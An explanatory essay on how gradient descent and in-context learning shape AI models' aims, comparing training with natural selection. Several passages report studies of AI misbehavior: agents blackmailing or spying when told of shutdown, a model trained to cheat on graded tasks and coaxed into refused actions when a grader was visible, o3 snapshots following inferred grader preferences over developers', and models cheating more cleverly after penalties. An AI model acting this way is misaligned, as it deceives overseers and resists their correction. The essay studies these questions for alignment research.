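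In his *Quick takes*, Soares doubts that rewarding good behavior determines what a model will care about. He writes that taking reassurance from a model's good behavior is like breeding squirrels to reproduce well and concluding that they would never invent birth control. Nobody expects squirrels to invent birth control, so the fact that they haven't isn't evidence of what they would do if they were smarter. He also expects human feedback to become less effective as it shifts from individual actions to high-level plans, because it will tie the AI's motives less closely to what people intended.

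Pope replies that he and Belrose were making a claim about the order in which models learn things. They think human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a model would be aligned well before it was capable enough to destroy civilization. That claim would answer Soares if true, but it doesn't follow from the update rule. Backpropagation computes the same kind of slope whether a weight helps a model care about people or only appear to care.

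The essay also extends its argument to superhuman AI, arguing that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next. A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts this if each generation can align its successor. But some kinds of control are weaker than that. Developers might use monitoring and other precautions to get useful work out of an AI safely, without being able to ensure that it or its successor has good aims. Control could then fail once the work becomes too hard for people to check.

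### Is selection a form of gradient descent?

Defenders of the analogy have a mathematical reply to all this. When mutations are small, natural selection itself approximates a gradient step.

The two-weight model from earlier shows why. Treat its weights, (1, 1), as a genome, and let a mutation raise or lower each of them by 0.1. There are four possible mutants. The parent's loss is 2, and the mutants' losses are:

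| Mutant | Loss | Improvement on the parent |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 2.645 | −0.645 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 1.805 | 0.195 |
| (0.9, 1.1) | 2.205 | −0.205 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.445 | 0.555 |

Multiplying each mutant's change in weights by its improvement and averaging the results gives a change of −0.02 in the first weight and −0.04 in the second. The gradient was (2, 4), so gradient descent would have moved the weights in the same direction, although nobody calculated a slope here. The mutations point equally in all directions, so a plain average of them would cancel out. Weighting them by their improvement shifts the average toward lower loss.

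A proof by Oly Sourbut generalizes this to any rule under which fitter variants are more likely to survive. It assumes that fitness depends on the genome in a fixed way, that the genome consists of continuous numbers, and that mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction. The simplest version also allows only one mutant at a time and no mixing of genes. A second version, which is more of a sketch, allows many mutations at once if they all eventually mix through the population. Sourbut says none of these assumptions is wholly true of real natural selection. For example, the fitness of a trait often depends on how common it already is, as with the ratio of males to females.

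Some readers think "equivalence" is too strong a word. The noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of examples, so it has a pattern. If two weights always matter to the same examples, their random fluctuations are correlated, whereas in Sourbut's model the noise is the same in every direction. The result may also be less surprising than it sounds, because a method that can only compare nearby points and has no preferred direction can only follow the gradient. The proof also concerns only the average step. With a billion numbers to vary, a single mutation is still almost at right angles to the gradient, so two processes can move in the same direction on average but take vastly different amounts of time to get there.

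Still, the proof rules out one version of the critics' case, in which selection is just blind trial and error and gradient descent is a fundamentally different process. Both improve a score through small local steps without looking ahead.

The proof does not affect the point about reach. In the proof, each gradient step changes a genome. The brain appears only through its effect on fitness, and nothing it learns in its lifetime appears at all. In AI training, each step changes the working network itself. Even if selection were exactly gradient descent, it would act on the instructions for building a learner, and the learner could still change a great deal between steps.

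The experiments by Qiu and colleagues come close to testing which difference between evolution and gradient descent matters. Like evolution, their method made random mutations and kept what scored well, but like gradient descent, it changed the weights of a working network directly. Models trained this way to give concise answers continued to behave reasonably, while models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless the researchers added a penalty to prevent it. The task was narrow and did not test long-term aims, but blind variation applied directly to the weights did not make the models any harder to control.

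## What gradient steps leave uncorrected during training

Suppose the two-weight model from the last section has a third weight, w3, which starts at 5 and multiplies a third input, x3. In every training example, x3 is 0. The slope for w3 is the error times x3, so it is 0 at every step, and w3 is still 5 after a million steps. The other two weights settle on values that give the right answers, and the loss falls to zero. If someone then uses the model on a case where x3 is 1 but should make no difference, the output is too high by 5.

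Gradient descent worked correctly throughout. The slope for w3 was rightly zero, because changing w3 would not have improved any training answer. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. It would eventually bring w3 close to 0, even if the right value were 5.

Few weights in a large network are as isolated as w3, but the same problem can arise when every weight moves at every step. For example, an agent in a simple game might go right if the sum of two terms is positive and left if it is negative. The first term is a weight a times an input that is 1 when a coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. The second is a weight b times an input that is always 1, so b is a constant tendency to go right. In training, the coin is always on the right, and the target for the sum is 1.

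Suppose a starts at 0 and b at 0.8. The two weights always have the same slope, so training raises both by the same amount, to 0.1 and 0.9. Their sum is now 1 and the loss is zero. If the coin is then on the left, the sum becomes b − a = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the agent runs right, away from the coin. Training could not change b − a, which was 0.8 from the start.

Real agents have done this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from 2021 and 2022 studies by Langosco, Shah and their coworkers. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a model's skills carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. Similarly, a classifier meant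 to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognize which hospital had taken them.

Anyone who notices the problem can fix it by moving the coin around in training, which gives a and b different slopes. The critics are right to stress this advantage over natural selection, but somebody has to think of moving the coin. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on tests that stand in for the rest.

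### Beliefs and aims

Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind in *AGI Ruin*, before the critics wrote most of their replies. He argued that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but misplaced aims may go uncorrected, and he names gradient descent explicitly in the passage that *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes. In his view, there is more or less one right answer to what the world is like, but a great many aims fit the training cases, and a mind could hold any of them and still endorse it after thinking it over.

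He expects this of any outer optimizer roughly like natural selection or gradient descent. The passage is the closest thing to a direct answer to the critics, because its argument doesn't require the model to change faster than gradient descent can correct it. He and Soares later granted that gradient descent learns far more per step than natural selection does, but that does little to weaken this argument.

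The update rule treats beliefs and aims the same way. The weight stuck at 5 could also stand for a false belief about something absent from the training data. But errors differ in how many training cases they affect. A mistake about falling objects spoils predictions about bridges, tennis and planets, so it will probably raise the loss somewhere. A misplaced aim might not raise the loss at all, though that is an empirical question, and the critics think that aims also affect a great many cases.

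### How far a correction spreads

Networks reuse the same internal features for many tasks, so a correction on one task changes behavior on others. Pope's claim that human values are easy to learn relies on this. A model trained on a large amount of human writing already has a concept of kindness, and training can connect its decisions to that concept more easily than build a separate rule for each case.

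The toy agent shows why the starting point matters. If earlier training had left a at 0.8 and b at 0, the same game with the same scores would have ended with a at 0.9 and b at 0.1. With the coin on the left, the sum would be −0.8 and the agent would run to the coin.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* describes a version of this with language models, by Chloe Li and colleagues at the Anthropic Fellows Program. They started with two identical models and trained one on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. They then fine-tuned both models on exactly the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and not Brie de Meaux. Afterward, the first model took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

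Both sides can cite this experiment. The two models were trained on the same examples of behavior, so those examples cannot have determined what each model valued, which is Yudkowsky's point. But the researchers did determine it, using ordinary gradient descent on a different kind of text. They then tested the method in scenarios where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and can resort to blackmail or espionage. The average rate of misbehavior fell from 54 to 7 percent in one model and from 68 to 5 percent in another. An existing OpenAI method reduced the rates only to 14 and 48 percent, respectively. Li's team did not test whether the improvement lasts through heavy reinforcement learning afterward.

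Other experiments also suggest that corrections spread widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 study in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. When asked for its favorite historical figure, it chose Hitler. Some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, thought this might be very good news, because training a model on a little good behavior might likewise make it broadly good.

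OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a realistic course of reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*. Training on health conversations alone reduced cheating on unrelated tasks. These results are the critics' best evidence on this point, because the training changed behavior that was never scored.

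A correction can also apply in some situations but not others. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Hacker Opus cheated readily on graded tasks. On tasks without hacking or grading it was no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it in the prompt that it would be graded and made the grader plainly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do. The cheating therefore spread beyond the tasks that had taught it, but apparently only to situations that the model took to be graded.

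That is reassuring about Hacker Opus's conduct with ordinary users, but good behavior learned from graded tasks could likewise fail to carry over beyond those tasks.

### One score for a long task

How much a gradient step can correct also depends on the kind of training. A model learning to predict text gets a learning signal from every word, while an agent in reinforcement learning often gets only sparse feedback on whether it reached its goal, as The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* explains.

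As an invented example, suppose each update uses 500 attempts of 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a grader scores each attempt once, at the end. The model then gets 500 scores for 10 million tokens. If it were learning to predict the same amount of text, it would get 10 million targets, one for each token.

The uncorrected stretch is still tiny compared with the human case. The attempts run in parallel, and nothing carries over from one to another before the update, so the model goes 20,000 steps without a correction, not 10 million. When an attempt ends, its text is normally dropped from the model's context, and only the update's changes to the weights remain.

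The more serious difficulty is that a single score covers everything the model did in an attempt. In common methods, if an attempt scores better than others at the same task, the update makes all of it more likely, including any parts that contributed nothing. Over many attempts, these updates should cancel out for a useless habit that appears as often in failures as in successes, but not for one that tends to accompany success without contributing to it.

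*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates the effect in a small simulation with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If nothing about the outputs themselves changes, only how often the model produces them, then

change in the average level of a trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait have a higher ω, on average, than outputs without it. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers sound very confident, and a grader checks only whether answers are correct. If the confident-sounding answers are correct more often, an update might multiply their probability by 1.2 and that of the rest by 0.95. The share of confident-sounding answers would then rise to 24 percent, although nobody intended to reward confidence.

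Behavior that is rare in training raises a different problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives an equation for how reinforcement learning changes the probability of an output. Leaving out the noise, it is

change in probability = learning rate × present probability × f

where f adds up how well the sampled outputs scored, each weighted by how much an update on it also affects this one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calls these dynamics "replicator-like", after the equation biologists use for competition between variants. An output that the model produces once in a million attempts will more likely than not never appear in 1,000 updates of 500 attempts each. No grader will have scored it, so any correction has to come from similar outputs, through f. For the same reason, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues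 that developers should pay attention to what a model tries during training, since that determines which motivations the reward ever evaluates.

As with a zero slope, a model has nothing to learn from when every attempt at a task gets the same score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the rate at which reward rises as proportional to the spread of scores among attempts at the same task. The equation has one constant, fitted on a single run, and its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains in each component of the reward across 318 training runs.

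The same report also supports the critics. The developers could predict how common a behavior would become from how common it was before reinforcement learning and how much advantage the reward gave it. When they changed the reward to discourage misbehavior, the misbehavior became less common, about as predicted. So when a behavior appears and a grader scores it, developers have a good deal of control over it and can estimate in advance how much.

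### Following the grader

A model that scores well could be doing what its developers intended or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart.

They trained two copies of a model on invented documents written like news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain way of writing Python code, the list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative, a for-loop. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

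grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the leadership wants them

If the first copy used comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favor. Instilling opposing beliefs matters because a single belief would prove little. A model that read only about graders liking comprehensions might use more of them because it had recently read about them, or because it guessed that users like them too.

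The researchers applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across three coding-style features, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow from early to late snapshots. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small and fairly flat, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everybody.

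The result was similar for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then cannot finish the task without it. The late snapshot's behavior depended heavily on whether its documents had described graders as rewarding honesty or task completion. The early snapshot's behavior depended on this much less.

They checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had a gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A second model that Redwood had trained this way showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the habit less deeply.

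The result doesn't fit the evolution analogy well. People came to care about proxies for fitness, but the o3 snapshots moved in the opposite direction, toward whatever they inferred the scoring process rewarded and away from what users and developers wanted according to the documents. If gradient descent tends to do this, it is better than natural selection at getting a learner to follow the objective it is trained or selected on, as the critics said. They also considered this good news, but it is good news only if the objective captures what the developers want.

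Højmark and colleagues do not claim to know why the model follows the grader. Their definition of a reward-seeking model covers both one that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting a high reward on the current task is only one of several similar motivations, some of them at least as plausible, and that they carry different risks. This is a more specific version of Yudkowsky's point that many aims fit the same training.

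It may also be hard to train this tendency away. Suppose a grader catches a lie and penalizes it. The model could become more honest, or it could learn that this grader penalizes lies of this kind, and either change would improve the score. As with the coin, the score determines only the combined effect of the two changes, and how much each contributes depends on how the model already works. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, says that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he judges that developers cannot yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

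### Does more varied training help?

Moving the coin around is a small example of a general remedy, making training more varied. Variety breaks up accidental pairings like the one between coins and the right-hand side, but it may also have a side effect.

*Physics of RL* examines this in a mathematical toy model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10,000 updates. If the updates are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced about 1,000 times, compared with 10 times if they are spread over 1,000 kinds. A strategy that works on every kind, such as figuring out what the grader will reward, can be reinforced up to 10,000 times in either case. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety of tasks by roughly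 the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives this sort of reasoning a more rigorous basis. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities, and they checked it on several reinforcement learning setups. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This prediction is about which traits spread and doesn't show that any particular model has come to care about reward.

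The same logic applies to honesty as well as reward-seeking, since honesty also works across environments if graders reward it consistently. The OpenAI experiment with beneficial traits seems to be an example. Reward-seeking has the advantage only on tasks where the scores don't match what developers intended, because an honest model loses points there that a reward-seeking one gets. Developers can reduce the number of such tasks, but in reinforcement learning they can't easily vary the presence of a grader, which is there in every task, like the agent's input that was always 1.

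The critics' argument about speed still holds. During training, a model can change without correction only within a single attempt, and it normally loses whatever it learned from its context unless the update puts it into the weights. Nothing in the evidence here suggests that a gap like the human one opens up during a training run.

Their third step, that training starts to change any part of a model that makes its performance worse, holds only if "performance" means scores on the cases that come up in training. Training corrects a disposition that doesn't affect those scores only when that disposition shares enough of its workings with one that does. The experiments suggest that this sharing is extensive, more so than Yudkowsky's argument allows for, but they also show that it can fail to extend beyond the graded cases. So although gradient descent can adjust all of a model's weights, developers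 have no guarantee about how the model will behave in situations that training never scored.

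## How a model learns when its weights are fixed, and how far that can go

A deployed model that is shown a few sentences of an invented language with their translations can often translate a new sentence, even though nobody trained it on that language. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that produce text one token at a time. To choose a token, a transformer makes a forward pass, in which a stack of layers turns numbers representing the text into a score for each possible next token. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Each layer includes a step called attention, which lets the newest token draw on all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, the layer has already calculated two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It calculates another list, the query, for the newest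 token and compares it with each key. It then adds up the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. The software stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

While the weights stay fixed, the stored activations grow with every token, and so does the text, which includes whatever the model has written so far. The model draws on both each time it chooses a token. If it notes halfway through a task that a file is out of date, that note can affect everything it does afterward. When a session ends, the software normally discards both the activations and the text, unless the developer has given the model a memory file. The next session starts from the same weights.

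The idea that fixed weights can hold a procedure for learning is older than today's language models. In 2016, researchers at DeepMind and a separate group at OpenAI and Berkeley used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks, which carry activations forward from one step to the next. The networks practiced on many small problems, such as finding the best of several slot machines with unknown payout rates, and received the result of each pull as an input. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the networks new problems. On new slot machines, the networks tried several and settled on the ones that paid well. Training had slowly shaped weights that let the networks learn quickly through their activations, much as natural selection slowly shaped genes that produce brains able to learn within a lifetime.

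### A gradient step inside a forward pass

In-context learning and gradient descent give exactly the same answers in one simple case, though they look like completely different processes. Suppose a prompt contains two examples, an input of 1 with an output of 2 and an input of 2 with an output of 4, followed by an input of 3. The correct output is 6.

Ordinary training would fit a model with a single weight, w, that predicts w times the input. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error, summed over the two examples. Both predictions are 0 at first, so the errors are −2 and −4, and the slope is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10. One step raises w to 1, which gives a prediction of 3.0 for an input of 3. The errors are now −1 and −2, and the slope is −5. A second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

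An attention layer can produce the same numbers without having any w to adjust, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). They used linear attention, a simplified version that leaves out the rescaling ordinary transformers apply when they compare queries with keys. Each example is one token that holds both its input and its output. The key is the example's input, the value is its output, and the query is the new input. The layer multiplies the three together for each example, adds up the results and scales them by 0.1:

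0.1 × (1 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 3.0

The layer does the same for the two examples, predicting 1 and 2 for them, and subtracts these predictions from their outputs. That leaves 1 and 2, which is how far off the trained model still was after one gradient step. A second layer with the same weights works on these remainders and adds

0.1 × (1 × 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 × 2) = 1.5

for a total of 4.5. A third layer would reach 5.25, and each further layer halves the remaining gap. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of adding it up, so their version needs a rate of 0.2 to give these figures.)

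The fixed weights contain the rate of 0.1 and the pattern of multiplication, but nothing about doubling. If the examples were (1, 5) and (2, 10), the same two layers would predict 7.5 and then 11.25, approaching the correct answer of 15. The rule the model has learned exists only in the activations for that prompt.

Training might never find such weights, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained small models on random problems of this kind, each with 10 examples and a new hidden rule. After a correction for scale, the weights of a trained one-layer model matched those they had worked out by hand, and averaging the two sets gave a layer that worked just as well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the trained layer went wrong in the same way as a gradient step whose learning rate is too high. Deeper models did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, because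 they had also learned to transform the inputs from layer to layer.

Nobody programmed these models to use gradient descent. Training them to predict well was enough to produce it. Von Oswald and colleagues call the result a mesa-optimizer, a term from Hubinger and colleagues. This counts against the first of Pope's three conditions, that a developer would have to create an inner optimizer deliberately. But this optimizer only fit the examples in the prompt, which the training loss also rewarded, so it had no aims that could cause trouble.

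These experiments are much simpler than a language model's setting. The problems are noiseless regressions with a few numbers each, and the match with gradient descent is worse with ordinary attention than with linear attention. Text also doesn't come with inputs and outputs already paired. When von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its output in separate tokens, a two-layer model used its first layer to copy each pair into one token, which left only the second layer for a gradient step. They expect their account to explain only part of in-context learning.

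Others doubt that it explains much about practical models. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that linear attention differs from attention in real transformers, and that the analyses depend on linear regression and a particular token format. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether unmodified self-attention is suitable for in-context learning in general tasks.

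*Learning without training* (2025), by Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google, needs fewer assumptions but reaches a less specific conclusion. In a transformer, the output of attention goes into an ordinary layer of weights. The context changes what that layer receives, and the effect is exactly as if the input had stayed the same and the weights had changed. With single numbers, suppose the weight is 2, and attention passes on 3 without the examples and 4.5 with them. The result with the examples is 2 × 4.5 = 9, which is what a weight of 3 would have given on the original input. For a whole layer,

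W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W d aᵀ ÷ ‖a‖²

Here W is the layer's table of weights, a is what attention passes on without the context, and d is what the context adds.

The identity holds for ordinary attention too, so it is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a model with frozen weights can't change its behavior. As an account of learning, though, it is mostly a change of description. The equivalent change in weights depends on a, so it differs for each token, whereas a real training step leaves one set of weights that applies to everything afterward. For example, if attention had passed on 6 without the examples and 7.5 with them, the equivalent weight would have been 2.5 instead of 3.

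### When training favors learning from context

Gradient descent can store an answer in the weights, or it can build machinery that gets the answer from the prompt. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, used ideas from evolutionary biology to predict which of these it does. (The ICLR 2026 conference lists the work under an earlier title, *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*.)

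Genetically identical water fleas grow a protective helmet and a tail spine if they detect chemicals from a predator, and save the energy if they don't. Biologists call this plasticity, and expect it where conditions change often and reliable cues reveal the change. In steady conditions, a flexible response can become a fixed one. The biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which made some develop wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred from those flies and eventually produced a line that lacked the cross-veins even without heat.

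Ku and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks. In one, the model saw 10 points on a wave and had to predict another. In the other, it saw two handwritten characters with labels and had to label a third, which was always the same character as one of the first two. The researchers varied how quickly the wave or the labels changed in the course of training, and how often the prompt was misleading. They then gave each model prompts that contradicted the current state of its training environment and calculated

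preference for context = error against training's answer ÷ (error against the prompt's answer + error against training's answer)

If a prediction is 0.1 away from the answer based on the prompt and 0.9 away from the answer based on training, the score is 0.9, so the model is relying mostly on the prompt.

The results mostly matched what biology predicts. The models came to rely on their weights in stable conditions, and on the context in changeable conditions with reliable prompts. The one exception was that when the labels in the prompt were always right, the character models went on using them even if the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that transformers may lose little by staying flexible, or that memorizing labels for 1,623 characters is too demanding to be worth learning.

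Some models also switched methods during training. In very stable conditions, character models first used the prompt and gradually moved the answers into their weights, like Waddington's flies. In moderately stable conditions, wave models relied on their weights first and the prompt later. Whichever method was easier to learn tended to come first. When the researchers cut the number of characters to 100, which made memorizing easier, the character models also started with their weights and used the prompt later.

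The toy formula from Hubinger and colleagues similarly predicted that a more varied world makes it more worthwhile to build a learner. The text used to train language models is extremely varied, and most documents contain good clues to what comes next. Training on it should therefore produce strong in-context learners whether or not developers want them. However, the experiments used much simpler tasks than language, and Ku and colleagues say the parallel with biology concerns which strategy is advantageous, not how genes and networks work.

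We can also infer only so much about people from water fleas, because a water flea's genes already contain both body plans and the chemical only selects one. An in-context learner might likewise be choosing among things its weights already contain.

### How much context adds by itself

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model can improve through context alone by optimizing its prompt while its weights stay frozen, and compares the results with reinforcement learning on the weights. The three tasks were predicting the output of computer code, solving math problems, and checking claims that require combining several facts. The researchers improved the prompts with GEPA, a method in which a second language model reads the first one's attempts, criticizes them and proposes a better prompt. The better prompts helped, but accuracy leveled off below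 what reinforcement learning achieved.

The researchers then combined GEPA with weight training. Before every six weight updates, GEPA revised a set of prompts, and the model trained on attempts that used them. The combined method matched the best result of weight-only training in a third as many steps on code and fact-checking, and in about 70 percent as many on math. It also seemed to have a higher ceiling, with fitted curves leveling off at 47.4 percent against 43.0 for weight-only training on code, 49.2 against 46.4 on math, and 25.0 against 17.3 on fact-checking.

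Both methods in the comparison update the weights, and the model needed up to three times fewer updates when a search was also improving its prompts. This does not show that context learns up to three times as fast as weights. The factor of three counts only training steps and leaves out the many extra model runs that the prompt search requires. The search also scored each prompt on the training tasks, so the context was regularly corrected, unlike that of a deployed model adapting by itself over a long session. Pope's calculation requires the number of steps an inner learner takes between corrections and the share of the results that it keeps, and this experiment measures neither.

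With the combined method, in which the model learns partly through its context, its outputs stayed closer to the original model's than with weight-only training, by up to 70 percent on a standard measure. The model could also still learn new things. When a model trained on math through its weights alone was then trained on fact-checking, its score fell to almost 0 percent within 40 steps and stayed there. A model trained on math with the combined method learned fact-checking nearly as well as one with no previous training.

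Lessons in a prompt can also be lost when new advice replaces old. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods of updating a model as its tasks change, mostly using one model with 8 billion weights. In one test, the model had to learn to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA improved its financial answers by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after GEPA revised the prompt for biology. In another test, on facts that had changed in Wikipedia, GEPA was the best of the eight methods at picking up the new facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 by the third round. But the model's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

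Changing the weights could do even more damage. One method, which trains the model to stay close to its previous version, halved the model's score on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. But the same method did well at predicting whether a company's shares would rise after its annual report, where the model had to accumulate weak evidence over several years. With either of the two prompt methods, the model learned nothing on this task that helped with later years.

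Written advice was most useful for practical procedures. One test used chains of tasks in an email program, where each task depended on the one before. A playbook distilled from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. By ten steps, the success rate was close to zero with or without the playbook.

These tests suggest that context is good for quick, local improvements but poor at accumulating knowledge. But in the main comparison, the model's reasoning mode was off, so it could not write at length before answering. People who think a model with frozen weights could keep learning indefinitely are relying on its ability to do so.

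### Could a model learn linear algebra from a textbook?

Steven Byrnes, who criticized both Pope's account of culture and his case for easy control, thinks a model can't learn very much from its context. In a thought experiment he proposed in 2026, developers remove all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices, or grids of numbers) and everything that depends on it from a language model's training text. They then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, no matter how long it wrote.

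His reason is that the concepts build on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense to somebody who doesn't know what it means to multiply by a matrix. A student who works through the book for weeks or months changes the connections in her brain, so matrices are familiar by the time she gets to eigenvectors. The model's weights never change, so on every forward pass it has to make sense of the book from scratch, in only as many steps as it has layers. He thinks its own notes wouldn't help, because they would just be more text about unfamiliar concepts. If the student could send her notes back in time to herself before the course, they would be more or less another textbook, he points out, and she would still need weeks to learn the concepts in them.

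Stored activations don't obviously solve the problem, because information in the network only moves from lower layers to higher ones. If the model works out what a matrix is by layer 50, later tokens can use the result only from layer 51 onward. One commenter connects this to the number of gradient steps a transformer can imitate. In the linear-attention example, each layer did one step, so a model with 100 such layers could do at most 100 steps, however many examples were in the prompt. Byrnes cites von Oswald and colleagues and accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, but he doubts that it can imitate millions of them, each building on the last.

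The main reply is that writing removes this limit, because each token the model chooses is fed back in at the bottom layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore do up to a million steps in sequence. The constraint is then how much information each token can carry. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each one conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations it came from consist of thousands of numbers.

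That is enough for some purposes. Working out that 47 × 36 is 1,692 takes several steps, but once the model has written the answer down, it can use it without repeating the work. The commenter who made this reply thinks new concepts could work the same way. The model might figure out what a matrix does and write a clear explanation, and later tokens could then use the stored activations for that explanation, starting in the early layers. He sees no great difference in principle, for calculating the next token, between getting a concept from stored activations and getting it from the weights.

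Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain clear explanations. If such a model couldn't understand eigenvectors from any textbook within one forward pass, it couldn't understand them from a textbook with its own notes added at the end.

Much therefore depends on whether the model could write something much quicker to understand than it was to work out. It obviously can for the product of two numbers, but Byrnes thinks no such text exists for a large set of interlocking new concepts. His critic thinks it might, at least for some model in the near future, because reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to notice when one isn't working, and to try another. He wrote that this process could be messy and very inefficient, but that the human invention of linear algebra was too. The critic agreed that the models of the time would fail the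 linear algebra test, and he became slightly less confident in his position as the exchange went on.

In the critic's favor, a model doesn't need to understand all of linear algebra to choose its next token. It may need only one definition and two numbers, and a long calculation can consist entirely of such steps. Byrnes accepts that a model could work this way in principle, just as it could follow the rules of a simple computer without understanding the program. But he doesn't think this is realistic or that it amounts to understanding, and counting layers can't show whether he is right.

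Another commenter worries that ten years earlier the same argument would have seemed to rule out a network that could do eight hours of expert programming, which involves finding one's way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replies that this isn't really learning for a model that has seen about 2 billion lines of code, which would take a person a century to read, day and night. He says such a model can get by on new combinations of what it already knows. He may be right, but this reply makes his claim harder to test, since almost any success could count as a new combination.

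Byrnes has proposed a clearer test for a related line of research. Some researchers record an agent as it improves at a task, train a transformer to predict the agent's actions, and report that the transformer has learned how to learn. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take an hour to beat a video-game boss and then beating it yourself in five minutes. Watching taught you how to beat the boss, but not how to work out a strategy. He suggests ending the recordings before the agent stops improving, to see whether the transformer can surpass anything it saw. One commenter offered a published result as a counterexample, but conceded after rechecking the graph that it wasn't one. Another had trained a small network to imitate 50 steps of a slot-machine strategy, and it continued successfully to step 100. But that kind of strategy requires little more than a running record of wins, which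 is far simpler than a new branch of mathematics.

### New ideas in mathematics

Nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, so he relied on indirect evidence. For example, mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had achieved a lot but had not come up with useful new conceptual frames.

This still looked right in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), the model cleverly combined existing ideas from several fields but pioneered no new techniques.

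By the autumn it was much harder to maintain. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture is that a certain kind of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. It implies that for many practical problems no efficient method can improve on the approximations we already have. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. A problem that specialists have failed to solve for so long may need an idea that none of them had, although a clever combination of known ideas could also settle it, as happened with the unit distance conjecture.

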